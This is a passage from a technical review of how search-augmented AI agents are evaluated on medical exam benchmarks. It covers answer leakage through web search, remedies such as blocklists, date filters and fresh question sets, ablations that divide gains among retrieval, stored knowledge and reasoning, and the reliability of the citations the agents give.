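| 61.7% | Questions whose wording turned up without the answer, search on | 8.0 | 6.8 |

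The 90.2% row is correct if the leaked questions were as easy as those with no trace of a leak and the agent would have found good medical evidence for them just as often. The 72.5% row is correct if the leaked questions were of average difficulty and search would not have helped on them without the leak. The assumption that search would not have helped is too harsh, because it evidently helped on the questions with no leak. If the leaked questions were roughly typical of the set, about 1 to 5 points is a reasonable range.

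The leaked questions may not have been typical. An agent searches longer when it is unsure, and a longer search is more likely to turn up a copy of the question, so leaked questions could be harder than average. The 61.7% in the last row is consistent with this. But a popular question about a common disease may have more copies online, which would make leaked questions easier. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, but scores on MedMCQA range from 61.7% to 90.2% among questions where the agent never found the answer, which casts doubt on that assumption.

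Running the same questions again with the leaked pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, would solve this. For MedMCQA, only 507 questions would need to be repeated. It would take less work to look up how the search-off run did on those 507 and replace the average in the third row with that figure.

If the detector finds only 83% of leaks here too, the true count is about 610 rather than 507, and the estimate rises from 5.4 points to about 6.5. Even then, well over half of the gain on MedMCQA would remain.

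If we use the search-off average for the other sets, leaked answers explain about 0.2 of the 2.3 points gained on MedQA, 0.4 of 2.9 on MMLU, 0.5 of 3.0 on Medbullets and 0.4 of 12.2 on MedXpertQA. They explain 1.7 of 9.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but that estimate is based on three questions. Leaks also can't explain most of the difference in gains between MedMCQA and Medbullets, two sets on which Tongyi scored almost the same without search. After subtracting the estimated leakage, the gain on MedMCQA is still more than three times the gain on Medbullets.

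### When the source is also the answer

Valyu returned leaked answers for most of the PubMedQA questions that Wang and colleagues gave it, but none on MedQA. The PubMedQA rate is 78% in the main text of their paper and 65 questions out of 100 in the appendix. Valyu can search PubMed, which holds the articles behind the PubMedQA questions.

It is debatable whether this is contamination. For the question about statins before heart surgery, the agent searches PubMed, finds a study of exactly that and reports its conclusion, as a careful doctor would. But PubMedQA hides the conclusion so that the model has to interpret the results itself, and an agent that finds the article can read the conclusion instead.

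The two teams also define contamination differently. Han and colleagues count a clue as contamination when it derives from the test set. The PubMed article existed before the test, so by that definition it is ordinary evidence. Wang and colleagues count the source article as a leak.

The right definition depends on what the score is for. The PubMedQA result is a legitimate test of whether an agent can find a known study, but it is a misleading prediction of how well the agent will answer a new clinical question, because few new questions appear in the same words in a published article. The same caution applies to the older RAG studies and the case-report test whose collections contained the source articles.

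Guidelines are an easier case. If a question asks what a guideline recommends, an agent that finds the guideline has done its job, because a doctor with the same question would find the same document.

### Leaks in the closed-book score

Memorised test questions make the gain from search look smaller because they raise the score without search. In *From Small to Large*, the strongest models could rebuild about 26% of the questions from the answer options. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could rebuild than on the rest. If that whole advantage came from memory, it would add about 2 points to a strong model's multiple-choice score (26% of 7.4).

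The true figure is probably lower, because easy questions are also easier to rebuild. When *From Small to Large* withheld the answer options, the advantage roughly doubled, to 14.5 points. Memorised questions may therefore distort open-ended tests more than multiple-choice ones.

The two kinds of leak, remembered answers and answers found online, also overlap. A model that already remembers an answer gains nothing from finding it online, which may partly explain why Gemini's 60 leaks improved its accuracy so little.

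### Blocking the sites that hold the answers

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from opening pages that contain the test. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five open agents with and without a filter that does this on BrowseComp, a general test of obscure facts that take many searches to find. The filter blocks dataset hosts and any address that contains a benchmark's name, and applies the same rules to search queries and results.

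| Agent | Questions with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, unfiltered and filtered | Overall accuracy, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

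The inflation was under 3 points for four of the agents and 5 points for Agents-A1. The filter did not change the ranking of the five agents, but it did change the gaps between them. Agents-A1 was 0.8 points behind Apodex-mini without the filter and 5.8 points behind with it. Uneven leakage could therefore distort a comparison of search agents even if the average inflation were small.

Filters miss pages that nobody thought to list. For medical exams the list would have to include flashcard sites, homework sites, social media pages and scanned books. A list that long could easily block useful medical pages as well. MedBullets, for example, is both the source of a benchmark and a study site that explains diseases.

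A filter can also remove too much. If it blocks real evidence along with the copies, the score may drop by more than the leaks had added, and the drop will overstate the contamination. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from a fixed collection, then had six models search the rest. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions with no search and 6.2% when they searched the stripped collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The remaining documents, many of them chosen because they looked relevant, apparently misled the models.

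### Limiting the search by date

Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. This assumes that search engines date page content correctly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested that assumption in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they collected around 100 pages, using the search engine's date filter to exclude anything published after the question opened.

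Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Some pages had kept their original date through years of updates. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. One article from 2016 contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date.

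El Lahib and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared error of the predicted probability, where lower is better and a constant guess of 50% gets 0.25. On 93 questions with at least one revealing page, a model scored 0.24 both without any pages and with only clean ones, but 0.11 with the most revealing pages. Leaks therefore accounted for all of the apparent improvement from search.

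Clinical guidelines and drug pages are also updated in place, so a date filter on medical searches would probably fail in the same way. A date limit also can't protect an exam whose questions were online before the benchmark existed, so a search limited to pages from before MedQA's release in 2020 could still find its questions. The limit would also exclude every guideline published since, the kind of information search should be best at supplying.

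### Searching a frozen collection

Researchers can also replace the live web with a fixed set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp, with a collection chosen and checked for the purpose. Every agent searches the same documents, which also makes results repeatable. On the live web, a search company can change its ranking between runs without notice. Wang and colleagues recommend using a fixed set of documents for medicine too.

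A frozen collection contains leaked test answers only if someone includes them. This can happen by design, as when models answer PubMedQA questions using a collection that includes PubMed. Results from a frozen collection also don't measure how well models do with the open web, since a curated set has fewer bad pages than a patient would encounter and the right document may be far easier to find.

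*ReSeek* (2025) goes further by adding documents about invented people and things to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and asking questions about them, so a model cannot have memorized the answers or find them on a website outside the collection. Medicine seems to have no equivalent. One would help measure how well a model finds and reads documents, but questions about invented diseases could not test whether search improves on real medical knowledge.

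### Writing new questions

Newly written questions have no older copies online, and several medical benchmarks now update theirs on a schedule. The largest is *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which has 6,605 questions about 1,407 patients, based on case reports from the first half of 2025 and checked by 239 physicians. The questions on each case run from the first examination to long-term treatment, and a case counts as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. The best model got 35.7% of the cases right.

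The team plans to replace the whole set every January and July, at an estimated cost of $53,500 each time. It also keeps a private set of questions that changes every month. In an early test, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. It could have memorised reports of the earlier cases, been unfamiliar with the medicine in the later ones, or both.

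*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities where verified physicians have replied. It has 2,756 cases so far, and 84% of the 38 models tested scored lower on cases dated after the model's training cutoff.

Both designs protect against leaks through training, which take months to reach a model, but much less against leaks through search. LiveClin's case reports are in PubMed Central, a free archive, so an agent that searches for the patient's symptoms might find the report with the diagnosis in it. LiveMedBench takes its answers from public discussion threads. The questions in both benchmarks are also public, and a search engine can pick them up within days. To give a fair measure of what search adds, either benchmark would need blocked sources or a private question set whose source documents are not online.

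*LiveBrowseComp* shows that questions about recent facts can control well for memory. Its 335 questions rely on obscure events from the previous 90 days, such as earthquakes and sports results, and every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort on both. Its questions are on Hugging Face too, so later tests will need to filter them out of search results.

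A small set of private questions is an easier way to check for leaked answers. *MedAgent-R1* tested its agent on 100 questions that physicians wrote about guideline changes from 2025. The agent answered 73.0% correctly, against an average of 75.1% on public benchmarks, and the paper concludes that memorised questions did not inflate the benchmark scores. With 100 questions the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the result can't exclude an inflation of several points, and the new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Running the same 100 questions with and without search would be more useful, because leaked answers could not have contributed to the gain.

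Private questions also need replacing eventually, because each test sends some or all of their wording to a search company. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread the questions further, as their own might, and that repeated small leaks will shorten a benchmark's useful life.

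## How can a gain be divided between retrieval, stored knowledge and reasoning?

Even without leaked answers, search can improve accuracy in several ways. Suppose a model gets the question about the woman with diabetes right only when it can search. The search may have found a recommendation the model never learned, or helped it recall one it had only partly learned. The extra turns may also have given it more room to reason. The score is the same in every case, so researchers rely on ablations to distinguish these causes. Ablations are experiments that remove or swap one component and hold the rest fixed.

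### Four runs of one model

The most informative ablation runs one model on the same questions four times. Besides the usual closed-book and search runs, one run replaces the search results with irrelevant passages of about the same length, and another supplies gold evidence, a passage known to contain what the answer requires.

Wang and Chen (2025) came close to this design in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They started from 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question with the answer yes, no or not enough evidence, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions under each condition. In place of web search, a retriever supplied up to three PubMed abstracts, excluding the review that the question came from.

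| Difference | What it measures | GPT-4o-mini, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Search minus closed-book | Realised gain | 79.9 − 60.3 = 19.6 |
| Gold minus search | Retrieval shortfall | 91.6 − 79.9 = 11.7 |
| 100 minus gold | Failures of reading or reasoning | 100 − 91.6 = 8.4 |
| Irrelevant minus closed-book | Effect of extra text as such | 58.1 − 60.3 = −2.2 |
| Search minus irrelevant | Effect of what the passages say | 79.9 − 58.1 = 21.8 |

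The closed-book score combines stored knowledge, reasoning and guessing. It is an especially poor measure of knowledge here because the correct answer was "yes" to 60.6% of the questions. A model that always answered "yes" would have matched GPT-4o-mini's score.

Some of the 8.4% of answers still marked wrong with gold evidence may reflect errors in the answer key. Wang and Chen checked 100 questions by hand and found 86 answers fully consistent with the source and 6 partly correct. The true failure rate could also be higher than 8.4%, because GPT-4o wrote the key from the same abstracts and a related model may misread them in the same way.

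The study's GPT-5 figures can't be read the same way, because Wang and Chen tested the other conditions only on 500 questions that GPT-5 had missed closed-book. GPT-5 scored 67.8% closed-book, and with PubMed abstracts it got 23% of those 500 right. The published 75.2% is 67.8 plus 23% of the remaining 32.2 points, which assumes that retrieval never spoiled a correct answer. If retrieval spoiled about 5% of correct answers, the rate that fits the Yale results, GPT-5 would lose 3.4 points of the 7.4-point gain. Even a random abstract turned 10% of the misses into correct answers, which Wang and Chen attribute to ordinary variation between runs, so some of the 23% is also due to chance.

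A gain in points also doesn't show how much of the available benefit a system captured. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, divides the realised gain by the gain from gold evidence:

$$R = \frac{S - C}{G - C}$$

Here $C$ is the closed-book score, $S$ is the score with search, and $G$ is the score with gold evidence. For GPT-4o-mini, $R$ is 19.6/31.3, or 63%. Two systems that both score 60% with search can have closed-book scores of 10% and 50%, so the search score alone doesn't show how much each system gained.

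Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, found almost no benefit from retrieval on a different task, in which three language models labelled 1,752 health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The average score was 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved PubMed abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence, on a measure that weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1. Retrieval therefore captured about 4% of the gain from the reference evidence. PubMed's coverage explains much of this, because more than half the claims came from a public health set, where the evidence is often a news report or policy document that PubMed does not hold. Even for claims with a known PubMed source, the retriever placed it in the top ten only 22% of the time.

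Wang and Chen's irrelevant-passage run was a weak control because it used one random abstract but up to three retrieved ones, so the lengths did not match, and a model can easily ignore an abstract on an unrelated subject. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) used a tougher control. It measured how often models endorsed a cancer drug for a tumour with a mutation that makes the drug fail, so a lower rate is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the drug in 44.6% of cases with no evidence and in 18.3% when it received the database entry describing the resistance. When the entry instead described a drug that does work against a mutation in the same gene, the rate rose to 52.6%. The rate moved in the direction the evidence supported, so extra text alone did not make the model more cautious.

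That study also shows that the rate of reading failure depends on how answers are graded. Even when given the contradicting evidence, the models still endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of resistance cases, depending on the model. Most of those answers only suggested considering the drug, and the models recommended it without qualification in 0.3% to 3.5% of all cases.

### Why gold evidence is hard to define

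A model can score higher with search than with gold evidence, because the marked passage may leave out a neighbouring sentence or a synonym that a longer text would include. Xia therefore treats the gold run as a reference point and warns that $R$ can go above 1 or below 0.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) reports small gains from giving a model more text when it judges risk of bias, meaning whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. The model scored 61.4% with only the sentences that experts had marked as evidence, 63.7% with a longer stretch of text, and 64.2% with that text plus retrieval. Gaps of two or three points are weak evidence because the study ran one model once. It is plausible, though, that judging a trial requires more context than a few marked sentences provide.

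Supplying the whole source can be worse. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked three small models 59 questions about American preventive care guidelines.

| Model | Closed-book | Whole guideline | Three retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

If the whole guideline counts as gold evidence, $R$ is 1.9 for the Llama model. $R$ is meaningless for the Qwen model, which did worse with the guideline than without it. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so the Qwen differences may be noise. But all three models did better with a few passages than with the full guideline. The guideline contained the useful text each time, but the models had trouble finding it.

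Many clinical questions have no single gold passage. For the woman with diabetes, a complete answer needs the revised recommendation, the kidney threshold attached to it and the safety limits of the drug, and these may be in three different documents. In the Yale study, clinicians listed an average of almost ten necessary facts per question. *R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 876 medical queries with the documents that support each answer. The average was between 2.1 and 4.4 relevant documents per query, depending on where the queries came from.

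The correct answer to about one in eight of Wang and Chen's questions was "not enough evidence". A Cochrane review can state that outright, but where no such review exists, the answer depends on many searches that found nothing. When GPT-5 gave that answer closed-book, it was right only 30% of the time.

Lee and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing questions that suit the design. Their rare-case test used only recent reports with at most three citations, because a much-cited case may since have led to a standard treatment. Each answer could therefore come from a single report. But the doctors they interviewed in emergency medicine and infectious diseases rarely consult such reports, so the test covers a small part of clinical practice.

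The gold run can also be split into finer steps. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a test of scientific problem-solving, gives models the problem alone, then the key concepts, then the documents that contain those concepts, then those documents mixed with distracting ones. A drop in accuracy between the concepts and the documents means the model failed to extract the idea, and a drop at the last step means the distracting documents misled it. The problems are built so that no model can solve them without the concepts but some can with them, which can't be guaranteed for real patients' questions.

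### From base model to search agent

The four runs don't separate stored knowledge from reasoning, since both contribute to the closed-book score. Comparing versions of a model can partly separate them. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research with and without search, and also tested its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. This divides the total gain on each question set into the gain from training and the gain from search.

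| Question set | Base model | Added by training | Added by search | Search's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6% | +5.4 | +2.3 | 30% |
| Medbullets | 67.5% | +5.7 | +3.0 | 35% |
| MMLU medical, longer half | 89.7% | +2.2 | +2.9 | 56% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 21.8% | +6.7 | +12.2 | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 12.8% | +2.7 | +9.4 | 78% |
| MedMCQA, longer half | 70.3% | +2.2 | +14.9 | 87% |

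Training added more than search only on MedQA and Medbullets, where the questions typically describe a patient at length.

The training column reflects more than reasoning, because training also changes what a model knows, and Tongyi's developers were training it to search. The column also depends on how the base model was run. In the DeepMed tests, a reasoning version of the base model scored 88.1% on MedQA, about the same as the trained agent with search off. Much of the column's 5.4 points on MedQA may therefore come from something the base model could already do if it reasoned at more length.

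A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues never ran the base model with search. The gain their table attributes to search is therefore what it added after training, and its effect before training is unknown. On MedQA, search and training together added 7.7 points, and the three published scores are compatible with different ways of dividing that gain. If the base model had scored 83.6% with search, the same as without it, all 7.7 points would come from training. If it had scored 90%, search would account for 6.4 points and training for 1.3.

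*BrowseComp-Plus*, the general test of search agents on a fixed document collection, gives a hint about the missing score. The related model Qwen3-32B averaged 0.9 searches per question, although it was instructed to use the search tool, while GPT-5 averaged more than 20. If the smaller base model searches as rarely, the missing scores would be low on questions that take many searches, but a single search might be enough for an exam question that one good page can answer.

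### Interaction and the Shapley split

A two-by-two design tests every combination of search and reasoning. For example, a model could answer immediately or reason at length first, each with or without search. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 60% | 68% |
| Reasons first | 70% | 85% |

Reasoning alone adds 10 points and search alone adds 8. If the gains simply added up, the model with both would score 78%. It scores 85%, and the difference is the interaction:

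$$85 - 70 - 68 + 60 = 7 \text{ points}$$

A positive interaction means that reasoning and search each make the other more useful. For the woman with diabetes, the model might need both reasoning to realise that kidney function matters and search to find the threshold. For other questions either one is enough, as when a model could recall a dose after some thought or look it up immediately. Leaving aside questions where reasoning or search turns a right answer into a wrong one, the interaction is the share of questions that need both minus the share that either can solve alone.

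The order of the steps now changes the division. Adding reasoning first credits it with 10 points and leaves 15 for search. Adding search first credits it with 8 and leaves 17 for reasoning. The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of how partners should share what they earn together, averages each component's contribution over all possible orders:

$$\text{reasoning} = \frac{(70-60)+(85-68)}{2} = 13.5 \qquad \text{search} = \frac{(68-60)+(85-70)}{2} = 11.5$$

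Each component's share is its gain when used alone plus half the interaction between the two, so the shares add up to the full 25 points.

The split is fair in that it does not depend on the order in which components are added, but it is easy to misread. Turning off search in the finished system would lower accuracy by 15 points, and adding search to the plain model would raise it by 8. The 11.5 points assigned to search are the average of these two effects, and no actual change to the system would produce that figure. It also does not mean that search produced 46% of the newly correct answers, because a question that needs both components cannot be credited to either one alone. A developer deciding whether to pay for search needs the 15-point figure, and the average is useful mainly for describing a system as a whole.

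Scores near 100% distort the measured interaction between components. If the plain model scored 85% and each component alone raised it to 93%, adding the gains would predict 101%, so the interaction would have to be negative even if the components worked well together on every question where the model could still improve. A negative interaction on MedQA for a current model would therefore be weak evidence of how well the components work together.

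Interactions are also noisy, because they combine the errors of four scores. If each cell in the invented example used its own 500 questions, the margin of error on the 7 points would be nearly 8. Using the same questions in all four cells usually narrows the margin, but the experiment still needs far more questions than a comparison with and without search.

Most medical papers remove one component at a time from a finished system. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) describes a system that answers from retrieved documents and from documents a language model writes from its stored knowledge. Removing either kind lowered accuracy substantially, and removing the model-written documents lowered it more. This suggests that stored knowledge, once written out, fitted the questions better than what the retriever found. But removing a component measures only what it adds when the others are already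 present. If both kinds of document contained the same fact, removing either kind alone would not lower accuracy, and both would look useless.

Each added component doubles the number of runs. Treating leaked answers as a third component, with the leaking sites blocked or open, would take eight. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) ran all 16 combinations of four modules of an AI agent. When a module is "off", the agent uses a default module in place of the tested model's, so each share measures an improvement over that default, and a different default would give different shares. Shares from the Tongyi ladder likewise depend on the particular base model used for "without training".

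*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components with an 8-billion-parameter model. On general questions that require linking several facts, adding tool use raised the score by an average of 17.7 points (its Shapley value) and adding reasoning raised it by 2.8, while adding planning lowered it by 2.9. On 100 school mathematics problems, the best combination used three components and scored 43%, against 24% for all five. A full system can therefore contain components that lower its score, and comparing it only with the bare model would not reveal them.

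### Changing one part of the search

Other experiments keep search on throughout and change how it works. BrowseComp-Plus makes this possible. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, and people have checked which documents contain the evidence. Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced a standard keyword retriever with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning.

| Model | Keyword retriever | Stronger retriever | All evidence supplied |
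|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

With a better retriever, GPT-5 scored 14.2 points higher and used slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question, down from 23.2). The model, questions and documents stayed the same, so the gain must come from the retriever. Measuring how much of GPT-5's score comes from search and how much from stored knowledge would also require a closed-book run.

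The last column shows how much accuracy could rise with better retrieval. Given all the evidence, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the rest could also be answered from the documents. With the stronger retriever, it lost 58 points to retrieval and 6.5 to reasoning. Some of Qwen3-32B's failures occurred because the evidence for 6% of the questions did not fit into its input.

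Both the retriever and the model contribute to the retrieval shortfall, because the model decides what to search for and when to stop. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 10 points when both received the evidence, and by 25 points when each had to find it with the same retriever.

In the same benchmark, the researchers used a two-by-two design, testing OpenAI's gpt-oss models at two reasoning settings with each of the two retrievers.

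| Model | Low effort, keyword | Low effort, stronger | High effort, keyword | High effort, stronger | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.1% | 13.4% | 21.1% | 34.6% | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 42.9% | −1.2 |

The Shapley split gives 19.1 points to reasoning effort and 11.4 to the better retriever for the smaller model, and 18.6 and 14.8 for the larger one. The interactions are small, so the order of the steps matters little here. But "reasoning effort" is a misleading name for that component, because much of its gain comes from searching more. The smaller model searched about twice per question at low effort and 24 to 27 times at high effort.

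BrowseComp-Plus is not a medical benchmark, and its questions are much more obscure than a doctor's. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer setting, Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. The study tested Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on 180 questions about hospital manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines. The model answered each question three times under each set-up. Fixed retrieval searched the documents once, using the question as the query, and gave the model the ten best passages. With interactive access, the model searched and read the documents itself and could run code on them.

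| Set-up | All questions | Filtering and counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10.7% | – |
| Fixed retrieval | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Interactive access, document tools only | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Interactive access, code only | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Interactive access, both | 97.2% | 87.8% |

Nearly all of the 10.7% came from questions about information that the hospital's documents lack, to which the correct answer is "the information is unavailable", so it does not reflect medical knowledge.

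Fixed retrieval did about as well as interactive access on questions about a single fact (96.3% against 100%). It failed on questions that require going through many entries, such as finding every payment category above a certain length of stay. Ten passages often can't contain all the entries. Even when they contained every entry, the model answered correctly in only 12 of 32 attempts, so better passages alone would not have made fixed retrieval as accurate as interactive access.

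The filtering column is a real example of how the gain credited to each tool can depend on the order in which the tools are added. Starting from fixed retrieval, switching to document tools raises accuracy by 58 points, and adding code raises it by another 13. Switching to code first raises accuracy by 74 points, and adding the document tools then lowers it by 3. Enda and colleagues regard the results by question type as exploratory, and the 3-point drop is a difference of only three answers.

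The model with interactive access also received an introduction to the document collection and seven written guides to its subject areas. The fixed-retrieval arm received neither, so some of the 15.9-point overall gain may come from those instructions, although the study presents interactive access as a single change. The team that developed the system also wrote the questions, with first drafts from Claude models, and knew what the system could do.

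### Sorting the questions by what they require

Another approach is to divide the questions instead of changing the system. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a small model to label exam questions as mostly testing knowledge or mostly testing reasoning. A question about which element poisons livestock counts as knowledge. A question about a pale, sweating mechanic with contracted pupils, who fell ill while repairing a tractor, counts as reasoning, because the reader must first work out that he was probably exposed to a pesticide and then choose a treatment.

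The classifier's training labels came from MedXpertQA, where experts had already sorted the questions into knowledge and reasoning groups. On 100 unseen questions, the classifier matched those labels 81% of the time, a medical expert 79%, and a rule based only on word count 72%. The distinction is hard for both people and models to draw, and question length accounts for much of their agreement. Across 11 medical and scientific question sets, the classifier put 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% on the knowledge group and 68.9% on the reasoning group.

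In an experiment by Thapa and colleagues, retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 8.9 points on knowledge questions and 7.5 on reasoning questions. They argue that a search engine can supply a missing fact but cannot easily weigh symptoms and competing diagnoses. That would imply that search helps mainly on knowledge questions, which these results do not clearly support. The experiment is a limited test of search, though, because the retriever returned similar exam questions with worked solutions, not medical documents. Simply telling the model to reason step by step added 8.5 and 4.7 points, so much of the gain from retrieval may come from the worked solutions showing the model how to reason.

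The Tongyi results are harder to reconcile with the argument. Experts labelled 76% of MedXpertQA's questions as reasoning questions, yet search added 12.2 points on that benchmark, almost twice what training added. Leaked answers explain very little of that gain. Search also removed nearly as large a share of the agent's mistakes on MedXpertQA as on MedQA. A question can require reasoning and also depend on a fact about a rare disease that the model doesn't know.

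Some questions require both knowledge and reasoning, which a single label per question doesn't show. *A multi-agent approach to neurological clinical reasoning* graded 305 neurology board questions separately on depth of factual knowledge, integration of clinical concepts and complexity of reasoning. A question can be high on all three scales, and search and reasoning probably help each other most on such questions.

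On some exams, there may be little gain from reasoning to separate out. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* tested GPT-4o and two OpenAI models built for reasoning, o1 pro and o3-mini, on 600 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam. GPT-4o scored 75.3%, o1 pro 75.0% and o3-mini 75.8%. The models did about as well on case-analysis questions as on the others. One explanation is that the exam doesn't require more reasoning ability than GPT-4o already has. Another is that missing facts about Chinese medicine and law held all three models at the same level, in which case search might have helped. The experiment had no search condition, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

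### Knowledge needed to search

One objection applies to all of these divisions: retrieval, knowledge and reasoning are not separate, because what a search returns depends on what the searcher already knows and infers. A doctor who suspects ehrlichiosis searches for it by name, while one who has never heard of it searches for fever and a rash.

R2MED tests how well search systems find medical documents. The relevant documents match the diagnosis behind a query, which the query usually doesn't name. On diagnostic questions taken from MedQA, keyword search scored 2.6 out of 100 on a measure of how highly it ranked the relevant documents. The best retriever averaged 31.4 across all of R2MED, compared with 63.2 on a collection of general search tests. When Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini's reasoning about the question to guide the search, the score rose to 41.4. That rise combines reasoning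 with stored knowledge, because o3-mini could only name a likely diagnosis that it already knew. The benchmark also defines relevance partly by the known answer, so a model that guesses the answer correctly will automatically search well.

No experiment can measure how much of a particular answer came from each source. The ablations measure how the score changes when one part of the system changes. Xia likewise notes that the four runs measure behaviour and do not identify the computation behind an answer. A developer can use these score differences to choose between a better retriever and a better model without settling where knowledge ends and reasoning begins. A paper goes too far when it reports the difference between two runs as the contribution of "reasoning" in general.

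An experiment can also keep the search the same for every model. Deka and Singh saved one set of queries and PubMed results for all 1,752 claims and gave every model the same passages, so differences between models could only come from how they used the passages. Yeginbergen and colleagues similarly used one model's queries for all nine models they tested. Such tests leave out each model's own skill at searching, which accounted for most of the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1.

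To measure the contributions of both searching and answering, an experiment would have a strong and a weak model each collect documents for the same clinical questions, then have each model answer from both collections. If the weak model did much better with the strong model's documents than with its own, the difference would measure the value of knowing what to look for. The Yeginbergen study covers only the half of this design in which a strong model does the searching.

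## How can one tell whether an answer came from the sources or from memory?

An ablation measures the average effect of search over many questions, so it does not show whether a particular answer came from the sources. Suppose a doctor asks about the woman with diabetes, and the model names drug B and links to the revised guideline. The model may have followed the guideline, or it may have recalled drug B from training and then picked a page to cite. The text and the link can be the same either way. If the guideline changes again, only a model that follows the page will change its answer.

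### Four groups of answers

Sivakumar and colleagues built RAG-X, a diagnostic framework that sorts each answer using two checks. The first searches the three retrieved passages for the correct answer, matching words and then meaning. In the second, a language model rates how closely the response follows those passages on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as following them. Their best pipeline on the 59 questions about preventive care paired Llama-3.1-8B with a strong retriever.

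| Group | Correct answer in the passages? | Response follows the passages? | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | 49.2% (29) |
| Information blindness (missed evidence) | Yes | No | 8.5% (5) |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | 33.9% (20) |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 8.5% (5), the remainder |

Sivakumar and colleagues' labels can't support their conclusion that accuracy of 71% hid a system that was guessing on a third of the questions. The paper describes a lucky guess as a correct response, but its sorting rule never checks whether the response is correct. It labels 49 answers (83%) as either effective use or lucky guesses, but only 42 answers were correct overall, so at least 7 of the 49 were wrong. The lucky-guess group could have contained anywhere from 3 to 20 correct answers, depending on where the wrong answers fell.

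The gap between accuracy (71%) and retrieval success (57.6%) is better evidence. The retriever found the correct answer for 34 questions and the model got 42 right, so for at least 8 of its correct answers, no retrieved passage contained the answer. Stored knowledge could account for these, since the same model scored 35% closed-book, which would give about 9 correct answers on the 25 questions where retrieval failed.

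The label "effective use" is also too strong, because a response can agree with a passage that made no difference to it. At the closed-book rate, the model could have answered about 10 of those 29 questions without any passages. The matching step can also miss a passage that states the answer in different words, so that an answer taken from the text is labeled a "lucky guess."

### What a citation establishes

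Most people would check the link the answer cites. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

Checking whether a cited source exists is the easiest test and the least informative. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, put 1,200 medical questions to five systems and asked for sources. Four of the systems had no web access, and only 41% to 69% of their links led to a working page. Newer models produce references that exist but have little to do with the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim, produced 577 different identifiers. Only 15.3% were clinically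 relevant, and 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. A doctor who spot-checks one of these identifiers will find a real paper and may not notice that it concerns another disease.

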